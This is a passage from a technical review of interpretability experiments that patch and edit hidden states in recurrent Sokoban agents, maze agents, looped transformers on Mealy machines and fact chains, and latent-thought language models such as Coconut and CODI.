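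These were sustained interventions, so they don't show that the agent could keep an implanted plan by itself. The direction edit covered only the first square of the long route, but in the examples that Bush and colleagues illustrate, the decoded plan had changed to follow that route after four moves. The network seems to have filled in squares that the researchers hadn't edited, which the 2024 scores could not show. This result resembles that of the stricter test described earlier, in which a language model applied the next move to an edited position.

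The agent-direction vectors also worked much better here than in the 2024 study. The two results are compatible because the researchers used simpler levels, edited several squares, and reapplied the edits. Together, the results show how much a probe's apparent causal power depends on the design of the test.

### Thinking steps and pacing

Researchers can give a DRC agent extra time without changing the board by adding thinking steps, in which the agent receives the same observation again and the environment ignores its action. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps at the start of a level increased the success rate by 4.7%, with a slight decline beyond 16 steps. The agent solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early in those levels.

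The decoded plans improve during this time. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 episodes and applied their probes at every tick. The probes predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately over the ticks, as measured by F1 score. In the 2024 study the plans also became longer. Together with the higher success rate, the rising F1 score suggests real improvement, though on its own it could mean only that the agent was becoming more committed to a plan, good or bad.

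Agents sometimes create this time themselves. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, although every move reduced its reward. Most of these cycles began in the first five moves, and the agent's plan improved faster during them than during other moves (F1 rose by 0.96 points per move, compared with 0.60). Walking in a circle also changes what the agent observes, so the new observations could have caused the faster improvement.

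The researchers therefore gave the agent $N$ thinking steps whenever it was about to start a cycle of $N$ moves. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as it had without the replacement for at least 30 moves. Since the board did not change during the thinking steps, the benefit in those levels came mostly from the additional computation and not from anything the agent saw while moving. Forcing six thinking steps at the start also removed about 75% of the early cycles.

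### The channels that carry the plan

Probes combine numbers from many parts of the state, which makes it hard to tell where a plan is stored. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the 2024 network and examined its channels one by one. A channel is a map of the board with one number per square. The three layers have 96 channels in their main hidden vectors. In many of them, a high value at a square means that either a box or the agent will move from that square in one particular direction.

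The researchers labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels: 20 for box movements, 10 for agent movements and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight select the next action, eight mark objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear meaning. To test the labels, the researchers stopped chosen channels from carrying content between moves by setting each channel's previous value to zero and letting the network recompute it from the latest observation. The channel could still contribute to short computations but not store anything for long. This test is more specific than ordinary ablation, which removes both storage and immediate computation.

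The agent solved 57.6% fewer medium-difficulty levels without storage in the 59 path channels, and 10.5% fewer without storage in the 37 other channels. To control for the difference in group size, the experiment also disabled storage in 37 randomly selected path channels, and the agent solved 41.3% fewer levels. The path channels therefore hold most of the long-lived information the agent needs, though some of it is elsewhere.

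The researchers then edited channels directly to make the agent take a different action.

| Edited content | Changes the action as intended |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe (2024) | 20.7% |

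The two highest scores are the weakest evidence about planning, because those channels hold the chosen action just before the network outputs it. The score for box-movement channels is only slightly higher than the probe's, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The gain for agent movement is much larger. The state therefore held usable content about the agent's movements, and the 2024 probe's effect was weak partly because its direction in state space was poorly chosen. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. They add that agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which would lower the 53.2%.

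Some channels store moves for later use. If two boxes must cross the same square at different times and in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push while a short-term channel holds the first. Once the agent has made the first push, the second appears in its own short-term channel. The lamp's colour moved between groups similarly in the corridor example, but here an event in the game determines when the transfer happens. The evidence for the transfer comes from average activity and the contributions to each gate. The two-stage patch described earlier would test it directly.

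### How the network extends and drops routes

The 2025 study also examined the weights that connect the path channels. These weights form convolutional kernels, small grids that compute each square's new value from the squares around it. Some kernels start a short piece of route next to boxes and targets. Others extend an existing piece by one square, straight ahead or, more weakly, around a corner. Routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet.

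Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a route from growing. The same extension kernels can carry a negative value back along the route, weakening the route until an alternative takes over. Where two directions compete at one square, the short-term channels inhibit each other and the stronger one survives, a mechanism Taufeeque and colleagues call winner-takes-all. They found similar kernels in four more networks they trained from other random starting points.

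The researchers tested several of these mechanisms by intervention. In a level with two equally good routes, they set the weights between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, and both routes stayed active instead of one suppressing the other. To test backtracking, they took 512 levels and collected cases in which part of a plan had collapsed next to a square with a negative value, then made that value positive. This prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

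Another experiment bears on why the 2024 edits hadn't lasted. The researchers used a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. Before the first move, they wrote both routes into the network's state, each stopping two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route stopped three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

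An implanted plan can therefore prevail even if it is worse, provided it covers nearly the whole route. This supports the researchers' earlier suggestion that leftover content on unedited squares had undone their edits. However, the experiment used only one level, and the researchers had also rewritten the shorter route, so it doesn't show how a complete implanted plan would fare against one the network had formed itself.

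The network's representation of a route also weakens with distance. The original agent solved zig-zag levels on boards of up to 15×15 but failed on larger ones. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the state by 1.2 let it solve boards of up to 25×25. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, where plans never had to extend so far.

### Whether the agent searches

These studies agree that the agent stores a plan and uses it, but differ on whether it searches for one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this. They had found no representation of each plan's value, and the thinking time a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

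Bush and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from watching decoded plans develop. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor where it would have blocked the way to another box. Over the following ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. The researchers saw routes growing from boxes and targets at the same time and described the process as similar to parallel bidirectional search. But their interventions tested only whether the finished plan influences behaviour. A network could produce the same sequence of decoded plans by correcting a single plan piece by piece, without comparing two plans.

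The 2025 study provides better evidence because it intervened on the process that forms the plan. Competing routes exist in the state at the same time, blocked ones weaken, and mutual inhibition selects one of them, all of which are recognisable parts of a search. However, the agent doesn't seem to evaluate complete plans by their expected reward. It loses reward with every move, yet the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length. Shorter routes usually win because they connect sooner, and giving the longer route a head start reversed this preference in the experiment with the 13-square route.

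Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless treat the strength of a route as similar to a learned value. They present the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal optimisation. The experiments support this only if a local competition between routes counts as optimisation. Under the stricter 2024 definition, the experiments show only part of a search algorithm. The researchers also can't yet explain how the agent switches between boxes, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes its plan.

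### Injecting a learned state into a new episode

In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so an agent can always rebuild its plan. An agent that sees only its surroundings has to remember more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained a GRU to navigate 10×10 mazes while seeing only the 3×3 squares around it. Whenever it reached the goal, they returned it to the start of the same maze but left its hidden state intact, so it could use what it had learned on earlier attempts. After enough attempts, it followed the same efficient route each time, and its hidden state went through the same loop of values.

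The researchers took a hidden state from one of these settled loops and injected it at the beginning of a new episode. An agent normally needed about 250 steps to explore the maze and settle on a route, but with the injected state it needed about 50. Because the injection copies the complete state, this speedup is unsurprising if the maze and the starting square are the same.

The partial versions are more informative. Li and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions in the hidden state that correlated most strongly with the shape of the agent's route. When they kept the injected values along these top directions and randomised the rest, the agent still settled after about 50 steps. When they randomised only the top directions, it explored for as long as usual. The first result also serves as a control for the second, because it shows that random values elsewhere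 in the state do little harm.

When the researchers added random noise to the hidden state of a settled agent, the agent usually left its loop briefly and then returned. The switch in the earlier worked example likewise recovered from a small push but not from a larger one. Agents recovered more slowly in two arcade games with many moving enemies or fish, where the observations repeat less regularly. By contrast, an injected state can have a lasting effect because it places the network on or near another loop that it can sustain.

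### Effects that return through the environment

Long-lasting effects in agents are harder to interpret than those in a network reading a fixed text, because an edit that changes an agent's action also changes its later observations. After an edit at step 20, a different action at step 40 might result from changes in the environment that the agent now observes, even if the hidden state lost the edited content long before.

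A small example shows how misleading this can be. Let a one-number state follow $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, as before, and let a researcher add 1 to it once. Suppose that the edit makes the agent step sideways, and that every later observation is 0.1 higher as a result. One step after the edit, the state differs from the base run by

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 = 1,$$

and the same calculation applies at every later step. The network appears to store the edit perfectly, although it forgets a tenth of its content each time.

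Replaying recorded observations separates the two routes. The researcher records what the agent sees in the base run and feeds those same observations to the edited network, whatever actions it chooses. In the example, the difference after 20 steps is then only 0.12, which is the part carried through the network's memory. In the reverse test, the researcher feeds the unedited network the observations from the edited run.

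| | Observations from the base run | Observations from the edited run |
|---|---|---|
| State not edited | Base run | Effect through the environment alone |
| State edited | Effect through memory alone | Both effects together |

The reverse test gives a difference of 0.88, and the two parts add up to 1 because this network is linear. In most trained networks they won't add up exactly, since an edited state may respond differently to the new observations.

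Replay can make the agent's observations inconsistent with its actions. For example, the edited agent may choose to push a box down while the recorded board shows the box moving right. This never happens in normal play, so the network may behave oddly. Thinking steps avoid this problem in Sokoban. A researcher could edit one square, hold the board still for several thinking steps and decode the plan at each tick. Any change on other squares must then have spread through the hidden state.

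The researchers ran the Sokoban interventions in the live game, and how much this matters depends on what they measured. When they scored only the action at the point of the edit, as in the tests of probes and channels, the environment had no time to respond and affect the scores. But those scores don't measure how long the edited content lasts.

The results for whole levels are harder to interpret, because an intervention can change the state of the game as well as the network. In the experiments by Bush and colleagues, an agent that had gone some distance along the long route may have reached a point from which continuing was the quickest way to finish, so an unedited agent placed there would have continued too. The fall in solved levels after removing storage from the path channels likewise reflects both lost memory and the consequences of early mistakes, which can make a Sokoban level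 unsolvable. Agents also drop a bad plan once editing stops, but this result is ambiguous for the same reason, since the edit may already have caused the agent to move a box.

Li and colleagues did replay fixed observations, though for a different purpose. They recorded one circuit of a maze, started the network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the recorded observations for 1,000 steps. Many of the states settled into different stable loops. Since the observations were identical in every run, only the hidden state could have preserved the differences. The researchers then kept only the loops that produced the same actions as the recorded circuit. Most did not, so they couldn't have lasted in the real maze, where different actions would have led to different observations.

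The injection experiment ran in the live maze. The agent's first actions must have depended on the injected state, because an agent without it explores when it sees the same starting square. After that, each correct step brought the agent to the next familiar view, which could have helped keep its state on the loop. The 50-step result therefore shows that the injected state can start the right behaviour, but not that memory alone sustains it.

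## Looped networks on tasks with known correct answers

In the Sokoban experiments, researchers could check whether an edited agent took the intended action, but they couldn't say exactly what it should do for the rest of the level. Small synthetic tasks solve this problem because the network has to follow a known rule. A short program (a simulator) can compute every intermediate result and what would follow if one were different. Each patch then has exactly one correct continuation, and researchers can count how often the network produces it. This test is much stricter than checking only whether the output changes, because a patch that merely damages the network also changes the output.

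Most of the networks that researchers have tested this way are looped transformers, so nothing new arrives from outside after a patch.

### Mazes, prefix sums and overthinking

The first such experiments used convolutional networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed in 2021 that a recurrent network trained on small puzzles could solve larger ones by running for more steps. In one task, prefix sums, the network receives a string of bits and outputs, for each position, whether the number of ones up to that position is odd or even. In another, it marks the path through a maze.

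Running for too long could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) called overthinking. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes their two remedies. The first, recall, feeds the puzzle back into the network at every step, and is also called input injection. The second, progressive training, scores the network after a random number of steps and sends no gradient back beyond a random starting point, so the network must learn to improve a state from partway through a run. Networks of this kind trained on 32-bit prefix sums could solve 512-bit strings, according to *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The looped transformers that Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained on the same data reached 128 bits in two of four runs and failed at 256.

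Partway through a run, Bansal and colleagues also altered the feature map (the grid of numbers that serves as the hidden state) and tested whether the network recovered. Recovery is hard to interpret in a network with recall, because the network can restore its answer from the puzzle. To learn more from such a test, a researcher needs to know what the state should contain at each step.

### A machine with a known state at every position

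Zhou and colleagues met this need with Mealy machines. A Mealy machine is always in one of a few states. Each input symbol moves it to a next state and makes it emit an output, and both depend only on the current state and the input:

$$s_k = F(s_{k-1}, x_k), \qquad y_k = G(s_{k-1}, x_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the $k$-th input, $s_k$ the machine's state after it, and $y_k$ the output. The functions $F$ and $G$ are just a lookup table, such as this one for a machine with three states:

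| Current state | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Go to B, output 1 | Stay in A, output 0 |
| B | Go to C, output 0 | Go to A, output 1 |
| C | Go to A, output 0 | Stay in C, output 1 |

Suppose the base run and the source run both start in A and differ only in their first input.

| Position | Base input | Base state, output | Source input | Source state, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | B, 1 | 1 | A, 0 |
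| 2 | 0 | C, 0 | 0 | B, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | C, 1 | 1 | A, 1 |
| 4 | 0 | A, 0 | 0 | B, 1 |

If a researcher changes the base run's state at position 2 from C to B, the only correct continuation is A with output 1, then B with output 1. A network fails the test if it gives any other continuation, including the original answers.

The real machines had four, six or eight states. Each prompt used new symbol names and gave the starting state, the whole lookup table in random order and a sequence of inputs. The network was a looped transformer with a two-layer block and 128 numbers per position. It received the prompt again at every loop, and each input position could attend only to the table, itself and earlier inputs. In the main models, the number of loops in training equalled the number of inputs, up to 32.

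These networks solved position $k$ at loop $k$, so the frontier, the boundary between solved and unsolved positions, advanced by one position per loop. The training schedule, which included every length up to 32, helps explain this. The last position of an eight-input sequence had to be correct at loop 8. Later inputs can't affect earlier positions, so position 8 of a longer sequence undergoes the same computation.

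### Swapping one vector at the frontier

For their main test, Zhou and colleagues paired sequences that used the same machine and had the same inputs from position 9 on, but whose earlier inputs led to different states at position 8. They copied the vector for position 8 after loop 8 from one run (the source) into the other (the base), then let the base run finish. The two sequences' continuations differed somewhere in 237 of the 256 pairs. In each of ten models trained only on the last answer, the base run followed the source's continuation exactly in all 237 pairs. State and output were both correct at every position from 9 to 32, with position $k$ read at loop $k$.

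The swap replaced only a small part of the complete state, which includes a vector for every other position and every line of the table. The base run's own first eight inputs remained in the prompt, so the network could in principle have restored the original content, but it probably had no time. Position 9 has to be correct at loop 9, so it must use the vector at position 8 almost at once, and position 10 then uses position 9. The swapped vector needs to last only one loop before the next position takes over its content.

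The controls fit the relay interpretation. Self-patches changed no prediction. In all 320 tests that replaced one position at a time, replacing position $l$ did the most damage at loop $l$. Replacing all the positions behind the frontier at once was nearly always harmless.

A reach of 24 positions is somewhat weaker evidence than its length suggests, because two runs of a small machine often arrive at the same state by chance and, given the same inputs, stay identical from then on. In a related experiment that swapped position 16, the two continuations differed in 242 pairs one step later, but in only 90 pairs after eight steps and 35 after sixteen. For most pairs, the late positions would have been correct without the swap. The exact match is still strong evidence about the first several steps, where the continuations usually differ.

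The results depended as much on when the researchers read each position as on when they applied the patch. When they read every position at loop 32, seven of the models had no swapped pair with a completely correct continuation, and the other three had one each. The unaltered runs had also lost most of their intermediate answers by then, so reading only at the end would have made a fully successful swap look like a failure.

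### Training a network to keep its answers

The last answer also disappears if these models keep running. On sequences of 32 inputs, they were 100% correct at loop 32, 61% at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64. Zhou and colleagues use the term "retention" for the ability to keep a correct answer readable, and found that it depends heavily on what the models are trained to do.

| What training scored | Last answer correct, loop 32 | Last answer correct, loop 64 | All 32 answers correct, loop 64 |
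|---|---|---|---|
| Last position only | 100% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Every position | 100% | 94.3% | 74.3% |
| One random position per example | 100% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| Last position, random number of loops | 100% | 97.9% | 29.6% |
| The same, with progressive training | 69.3% | 58.5% | 0% |

Scoring a random position helps because the network sometimes has to show an early answer many loops after computing it. Like scoring only the last position, this method scores one position per example. Its small advantage over scoring every position isn't reliable, since it comes from a single model. Of the three models trained with every position scored, one dropped to 83% while the other two stayed at 100%.

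The networks in the last two rows were trained on the same examples with the same random numbers of loops, and differ only in whether gradients reached the early loops. Progressive training prevented two of its three models from learning the task properly, so their low scores at loop 64 don't reflect forgetting. The third model learned the task, but its score fell to 27% by loop 96. These results count against using progressive training here, but they aren't a failed replication of the 2022 work, because Zhou and colleagues adapted the method to a different architecture and task.

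They also tried to locate the first failure in models trained on the last position. Across six models, 771 sequences were correct at loop 32 and wrong at loop 33. Resetting position 31 to its value from one loop earlier corrected 585 of them, and resetting positions 31 and 32 together corrected all 771. The double reset makes the network roughly repeat loop 32, which gave the correct answer, so its success was almost as predictable as that of a complete-state patch.

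### Late swaps

A researcher can patch a position long after the network has solved it and still read the results, but only in models that retain their answers. In six models that had learned with every position scored, Zhou and colleagues replaced the vector at position 16 at various loops, using a source vector from the same loop each time. The models produced the source's exact continuation in 93.9% of pairs when the swap was at loop 16, in 17.7% when it was one loop later, and in none when it was four loops later, although the readout could still decode the correct answer from the vectors. By loop 20 the frontier had reached position 20, and replacing that position's vector redirected position 21 in 93.5% of pairs.

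A late swap can fail because the new vector is unsuitable or because the rest of the network no longer depends on it. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers made two changes at loop 20. They inserted the source's loop-16 vector at position 16 and reset position 17 to the base run's loop-16 vector. They then read position 17 one loop later.

| Change made at loop 20 | Position 17 gives the source's answer |
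|---|---|
| Source vector from loop 16 at position 16 | 0% |
| Position 17 reset to its loop-16 vector | 26.2% |
| Both | 94.6% |
| Reset, with a source vector from loop 20 instead | 26.3% |

Position 17 could still use the state at position 16, as long as position 17 was at the stage where it normally does so. The source vector from loop 20 had no effect beyond that of the reset. The readout decoded the correct answer from that vector in every pair, but position 17 could not use that content at that stage.

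### Freezing a position when its answer appears

Some adaptive networks save computation by stopping work on positions that seem finished. The Universal Transformer, an early looped model, halts each position separately and copies its state unchanged into all later steps. This works only if the rest of the network can use a state that no longer changes. Zhou and colleagues call a state reusable if freezing it does not spoil the answers at later positions.

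They froze each position's vector at the loop where its answer first appeared, writing it back after every later loop. As a control, they saved the answers outside the network without altering the states. They later ran a similar test on the maze network that Bansal and colleagues released, freezing each pixel after its prediction changed for the last time.

| Loops between answer and freezing | Trained on a random position | Trained with random numbers of loops | Maze network, 9×9 mazes solved |
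|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 6.3% | 0 of 32 |
| 1 | 80.2% | 20.2% | 3 of 32 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 87.2% | 28 of 32 |
| 4 | 100% | 99.8% | 32 of 32 |
| No freezing | 100% | 99.9% | 32 of 32 |

The percentages are for the last answer, averaged over three models in each column. These models retain answers well, but immediate freezing reduced their accuracy to below the roughly 9% expected from random guessing among a machine's own states and outputs. Saving the answers outside the network preserved nearly all of them, so the answers were already correct when the researchers froze the states. Larger models, with about 32 times as many parameters in the block, failed in the same way.

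The errors began at position 3. When the network computes that position at loop 3, the only difference from a normal run is that position 1 has missed its second update. In the models trained on the last position, this missing update lowered accuracy at position 3 to 68%, and the errors accumulated from there. Freezing only the first eight of the 32 positions was nearly as harmful. The last answer was then correct in at most 12% of cases in the six smaller models trained on the last position, and in at most 30% in any model.

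The later updates might complete the stored content in some way that the readout doesn't need but the next positions do. Zhou and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the updates carry information about timing. The network has no position labels, so a later position may identify its immediate predecessor by how recently that predecessor found its answer, and a frozen vector would always look recent. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations, but the other results fit the timing account rather well. Withholding an update did harm, but replacing the positions behind the frontier with vectors from other runs did little, so their exact content seems not to matter at that point. Position 17 likewise needed a fresh vector from position 16 and could not use one that was four loops old. A direct test would be to give a frozen vector the change that normally comes with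 age, without altering its answer.

The maze result shows that the effect isn't limited to one kind of network. The unfrozen maze network solved all 32 mazes at every iteration from 25 to 120, so it kept its solutions, as intended. Freezing all pixels together at iteration 30, after the network had finished, did no harm. On 33×33 mazes, which the network was still solving at iteration 30, the same freeze reduced the number solved from 19 to zero. But this result comes from a single trained network, and its output at each pixel also depends on the neighbouring pixels, so freezing a pixel's state doesn't completely fix its answer. The main evidence comes from one family of synthetic tasks and one architecture. The swaps replaced whole vectors, so they don't show which of the 128 numbers hold the state.

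### How damage spreads and whether a transplant lasts

A frontier can move faster or slower than one position per loop. Zhang and colleagues trained looped transformers on a related task in which each symbol stands for a rearrangement of a few objects, and the network has to report, at each position, the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. When a network had as many loops as symbols in training, its frontier advanced one position per loop. With half or a quarter as many loops, it advanced two or four positions per loop, and with twice as many, about half a position. Across 23 models, speed was almost exactly proportional to the ratio of symbols to loops in training. A patch at position 8, loop 8 therefore hits the frontier in a network that advances one position per loop, but in a network that advances two, it hits a position solved four loops earlier.

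The number of loops used in training also affected overthinking. On 32-symbol sequences, small models trained with few loops reached 97% accuracy at loop 16, then fell to 78% by loop 48. Models trained with more loops stayed stable for longer.

To test whether the frontier was causal, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position and one loop, ran the remaining loops and recorded which answers became wrong. In all 72 combinations of position and loop that they tried, damage appeared only at later positions. In the main networks, damage could not have reached earlier positions anyway. These networks have no position labels, so they could learn an order-dependent task only if each position attends to earlier ones alone, which prevents damage from spreading backward. The pattern among later positions is more informative. Answers stayed correct at positions the frontier had already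 passed and became wrong at those it had not yet reached, and the boundary between them moved at each network's measured speed. When the researchers patched parts of the block separately, they found that the attention in its first layer carried nearly all the damage from one position to another.

The networks differed in whether the damaged position itself recovered. In three of the four models that Zhang and colleagues list, damaging an answer behind the frontier made it wrong in at least 95% of cases, and it stayed wrong. The fourth model, trained on rearrangements of five objects, repaired such damage within one loop, and the answer ended up wrong in only 2% of cases.

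A transplant gave the same contrast. At loop 16, the researchers copied the states of all the solved positions from one run into another. A network that doesn't repair damage kept 97–100% of the transplanted answers. The self-repairing network kept 2% and returned to the answers for its own input at 99% of positions. The transplant had replaced the neighbouring states too, so the network can't have relied on them and must have worked the answers out again from the input, which is restoration in a trained network. The copying procedure evidently works, since the first network kept the transplanted answers, so the difference lies in what the networks do afterwards.

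The transplant test measured only whether the copied positions kept their answers, while the swaps in Mealy machines tested whether later positions continued correctly from the copied result. A network could pass either test and fail the other. For example, in the models that Zhou and colleagues trained on the last position, a swap at the frontier redirects every later answer, but the swapped answer itself is then lost.

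### Intermediate result or finished answer

Two further studies used tasks in which the network follows a chain of links and outputs only the endpoint. In these tasks, a patch that produces the source run's answer could have transferred either an intermediate result, from which the network continued, or something closer to the answer.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave looped transformers a shuffled list of the links in a 16-node cycle, a starting node and a number of hops. Using probes at the position just before the answer, they found the intermediate nodes in order, roughly one more per loop in a model with a four-layer block and eight loops. They call this pattern a staircase. The first hop took about two loops, and later the model sometimes made two hops in one loop. A model with only four loops made several hops in each.

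To test whether the model uses these states, Sesodia and colleagues took a source prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node. They copied its states into the original prompt's run at two positions, the one just before the answer and the answer's first digit, then let the remaining loops finish. On six-hop questions, copying after loop 2 made all the answers match the source's in two of the three models they plot. In the third, all the answers matched only when the states were copied after loop 6 or later. An untrained network gave neither prompt's answer.

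This patch comes close to replacing the whole state, because the list of links is the same in both prompts and the model assembles its answer at the copied positions. Once those positions hold everything specific to the question, the model has to give the source's answer. The result therefore shows when the model stops using the original starting node elsewhere in the prompt, but not that the copied state contains the node reached so far.

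A second test could have shown that the state holds the current node. It used a source prompt with the same starting node but a different cycle. If the state does hold the current node, the model should take the first few hops on the source's cycle and the rest on the cycle in its own prompt. The resulting node is an exact counterfactual, like those Mealy machines provide. Only one of five models produced this node more often than chance (6%), and it did so at most 19% of the time. No model with sixteen loops produced it more often than chance.

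This failure weakens the step-by-step interpretation but does not refute it. The predicted node is correct only if the model makes exactly one hop per loop, which the probes support only roughly. The model may also store its place in a form specific to the prompt, such as a link's position in the shuffled list, which would not carry over to a prompt with a different list. Using probes to find the same stage of the walk in each run, and patching there, would address the first problem.

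Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) matched their runs in this way in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* They used a network released by Kohli and colleagues that runs a four-layer block six times. It has memorised 2,000 facts linking 200 entities through ten kinds of relation. Each question names a starting entity and ten relations, and the network has to follow them through its stored facts to the tenth entity. Neither the prompt nor the training target includes the entities in between.

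The researchers used probes at the start of a loop to find how far along the chain the network had got. They kept only pairs of runs that had reached the same point with different entities, and patched only the position of the relation leading to the latest entity. They copied only the part of the 768-number vector that lies along 199 directions the probes use to tell entities apart. As a control, they copied the difference along 199 random directions, scaled to the same length.

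| Patched at the start of loop | Latest entity decoded | Source's final answer, entity directions | Whole vector | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 98.6% | 98.6% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 1st | 97.2% | 98.4% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 3rd | 94.3% | 96.2% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 5th or 6th | 79.1% | 84.3% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 8th | 88.4% | 92.4% | 20.8% |

Patching the entity directions worked nearly as well as patching the whole vector. The random directions are a demanding control because any 199 of the 768 dimensions capture about a quarter of the squared difference between the two runs, and so capture some of the entity too. The first row is not comparable with the others because no intermediate entity exists at that point. The patch there changes the network's input, and even patching random directions redirected half the answers.

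The order in which the effects appeared also suggests that the patch wrote an intermediate result. For patches at loops 2 to 4, probes one loop later found the source's next two entities in 81–98% of cases and the third in 31–71%, while the fourth had hardly changed. For patches at loops 1 to 4, the network's own output gave the source's final answer before loop 5 in at most 0.4% of cases. A patch that pushed the network directly towards that answer would probably have made it appear earlier.

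Massoli and colleagues also tested whether the patch transferred information about how the run had reached the entity, as well as the entity itself. They copied from runs that had reached the same entity through other relations, with the rest of the chain unchanged. The answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases when they copied the entity directions, and in 98–99.5% when they copied the whole vector. In the comparable control for Mealy machines, copying a whole vector from a run that had reached the same state through different inputs preserved the next answer in 95% of cases in models trained on every position, and in all cases in models trained on the last position.

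All the patching results on stored facts come from one trained network, since the three repetitions used different test questions but the same weights. Matching by stage also excludes many runs. At loop 4, the network had reached the selected point in the chain on only 51% of the test questions, so the 79% success rate there applies to runs on the network's most common schedule.

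## Language models that feed hidden vectors back as thoughts: Coconut and CODI

Coconut and CODI are language models that learn from written reasoning and are then trained to do the same reasoning in a few hidden vectors. The network that followed chains of stored facts, by contrast, was never shown the intermediate entities written out.

Both models use latent thoughts, in which the last layer's output vector becomes the next input in place of a word. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), researchers widely treat these thoughts as a scratchpad that the model consults before it answers. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, describe both models with the same pair of equations:

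$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \ldots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $F$ gives the last layer's output at the latest position, and $e_{t+1}$ is the next thought. Coconut feeds this output back unchanged, while CODI usually puts it through a small learned projection $g$ first. In nearly all the experiments below, the model produces six thoughts, then returns to words and gives its answer.

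### How training replaces the written steps

Coconut's training replaces the written reasoning steps with thoughts in stages, until no written steps remain. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They first trained each model to write its reasoning, then continued training with thoughts. The training loss covers only the visible text, so nothing specifies what a thought should contain.

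CODI trains a single network in two modes at once. In teacher mode it writes out its reasoning and the answer, and in student mode it produces a fixed number of thoughts and then the answer. According to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), the loss has the form

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{latent}} + \beta L_{\text{written}} + \delta L_{\text{match}}.$$

The first two terms score the student and teacher modes. The third is the absolute difference between the two modes' hidden states just before the answer, and it adjusts only the student. It therefore constrains the state that the thoughts lead to, but not the individual thoughts.

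### A thought also leaves keys and values

At every position, each layer of a transformer stores a key and a value. At later positions, the model uses the keys to weight the earlier positions, then adds up their values using those weights. A thought occupies a position just as a word does, so it can affect the answer through the next thought, which the model computes from it, or through the keys and values at its position, which the model can use directly when it computes the answer.

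If a researcher sets the third thought to zero, the keys and values at the third position change, and so does the fourth thought. But the third position can still attend to the prompt and the first two thoughts, so the model may restore much of what the researcher removed from these untouched parts of the state within a single step.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
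| Overwrite the third thought vector | The input to the third position and everything that depends on it | Keys and values of the prompt and the first two thoughts |
| Patch a middle layer at the third position | Keys and values in higher layers, and the fourth thought | Keys and values in lower layers |
| Edit the third position's stored keys and values after the fourth thought exists | What later positions read from the third | The fourth thought vector |
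| Block the answer's attention to the third position | What the answer reads there directly | Anything that later thoughts have already copied |

The difference is greatest at the last thought in CODI. The next input is a learned marker that ends the thoughts, so the model never uses the output vector from the last thought, and changing that vector can't affect the answer. Changing the keys and values at the same position can still affect it.

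### Removing one thought at a time

Li and colleagues tested Coconut and CODI versions of three language models: GPT-2, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion. They set one of the six thought vectors to zero, let the model continue, and counted how often the final answer changed.

On GSM8K, several models changed their answers to 10–20% or more of the 1,319 test questions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the rate was mostly below 10%. With the same underlying language model, Coconut generally changed more answers than CODI, especially on GSM8K. Stronger language models changed fewer. The effect also depended on which thought was removed, and in several cases it was largest for thoughts in the middle of the sequence.

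Li and colleagues take the gap between the two tasks as a sign that arithmetic relies more on the thoughts. This is plausible, but the format of the answers may contribute. On arithmetic, a slightly disturbed model can produce many different numbers, whereas on CommonsenseQA it has to move from one of five options to another. The flip rate also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, so a rate of 15% doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 15 points.

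Zero is an unusual value for a thought, so the researchers also tried averages and random noise on the CODI version of Llama. The weaker changes flipped fewer answers, but the same steps were still the most sensitive. The pattern is therefore less likely to come from the choice of zero, at least in that model.

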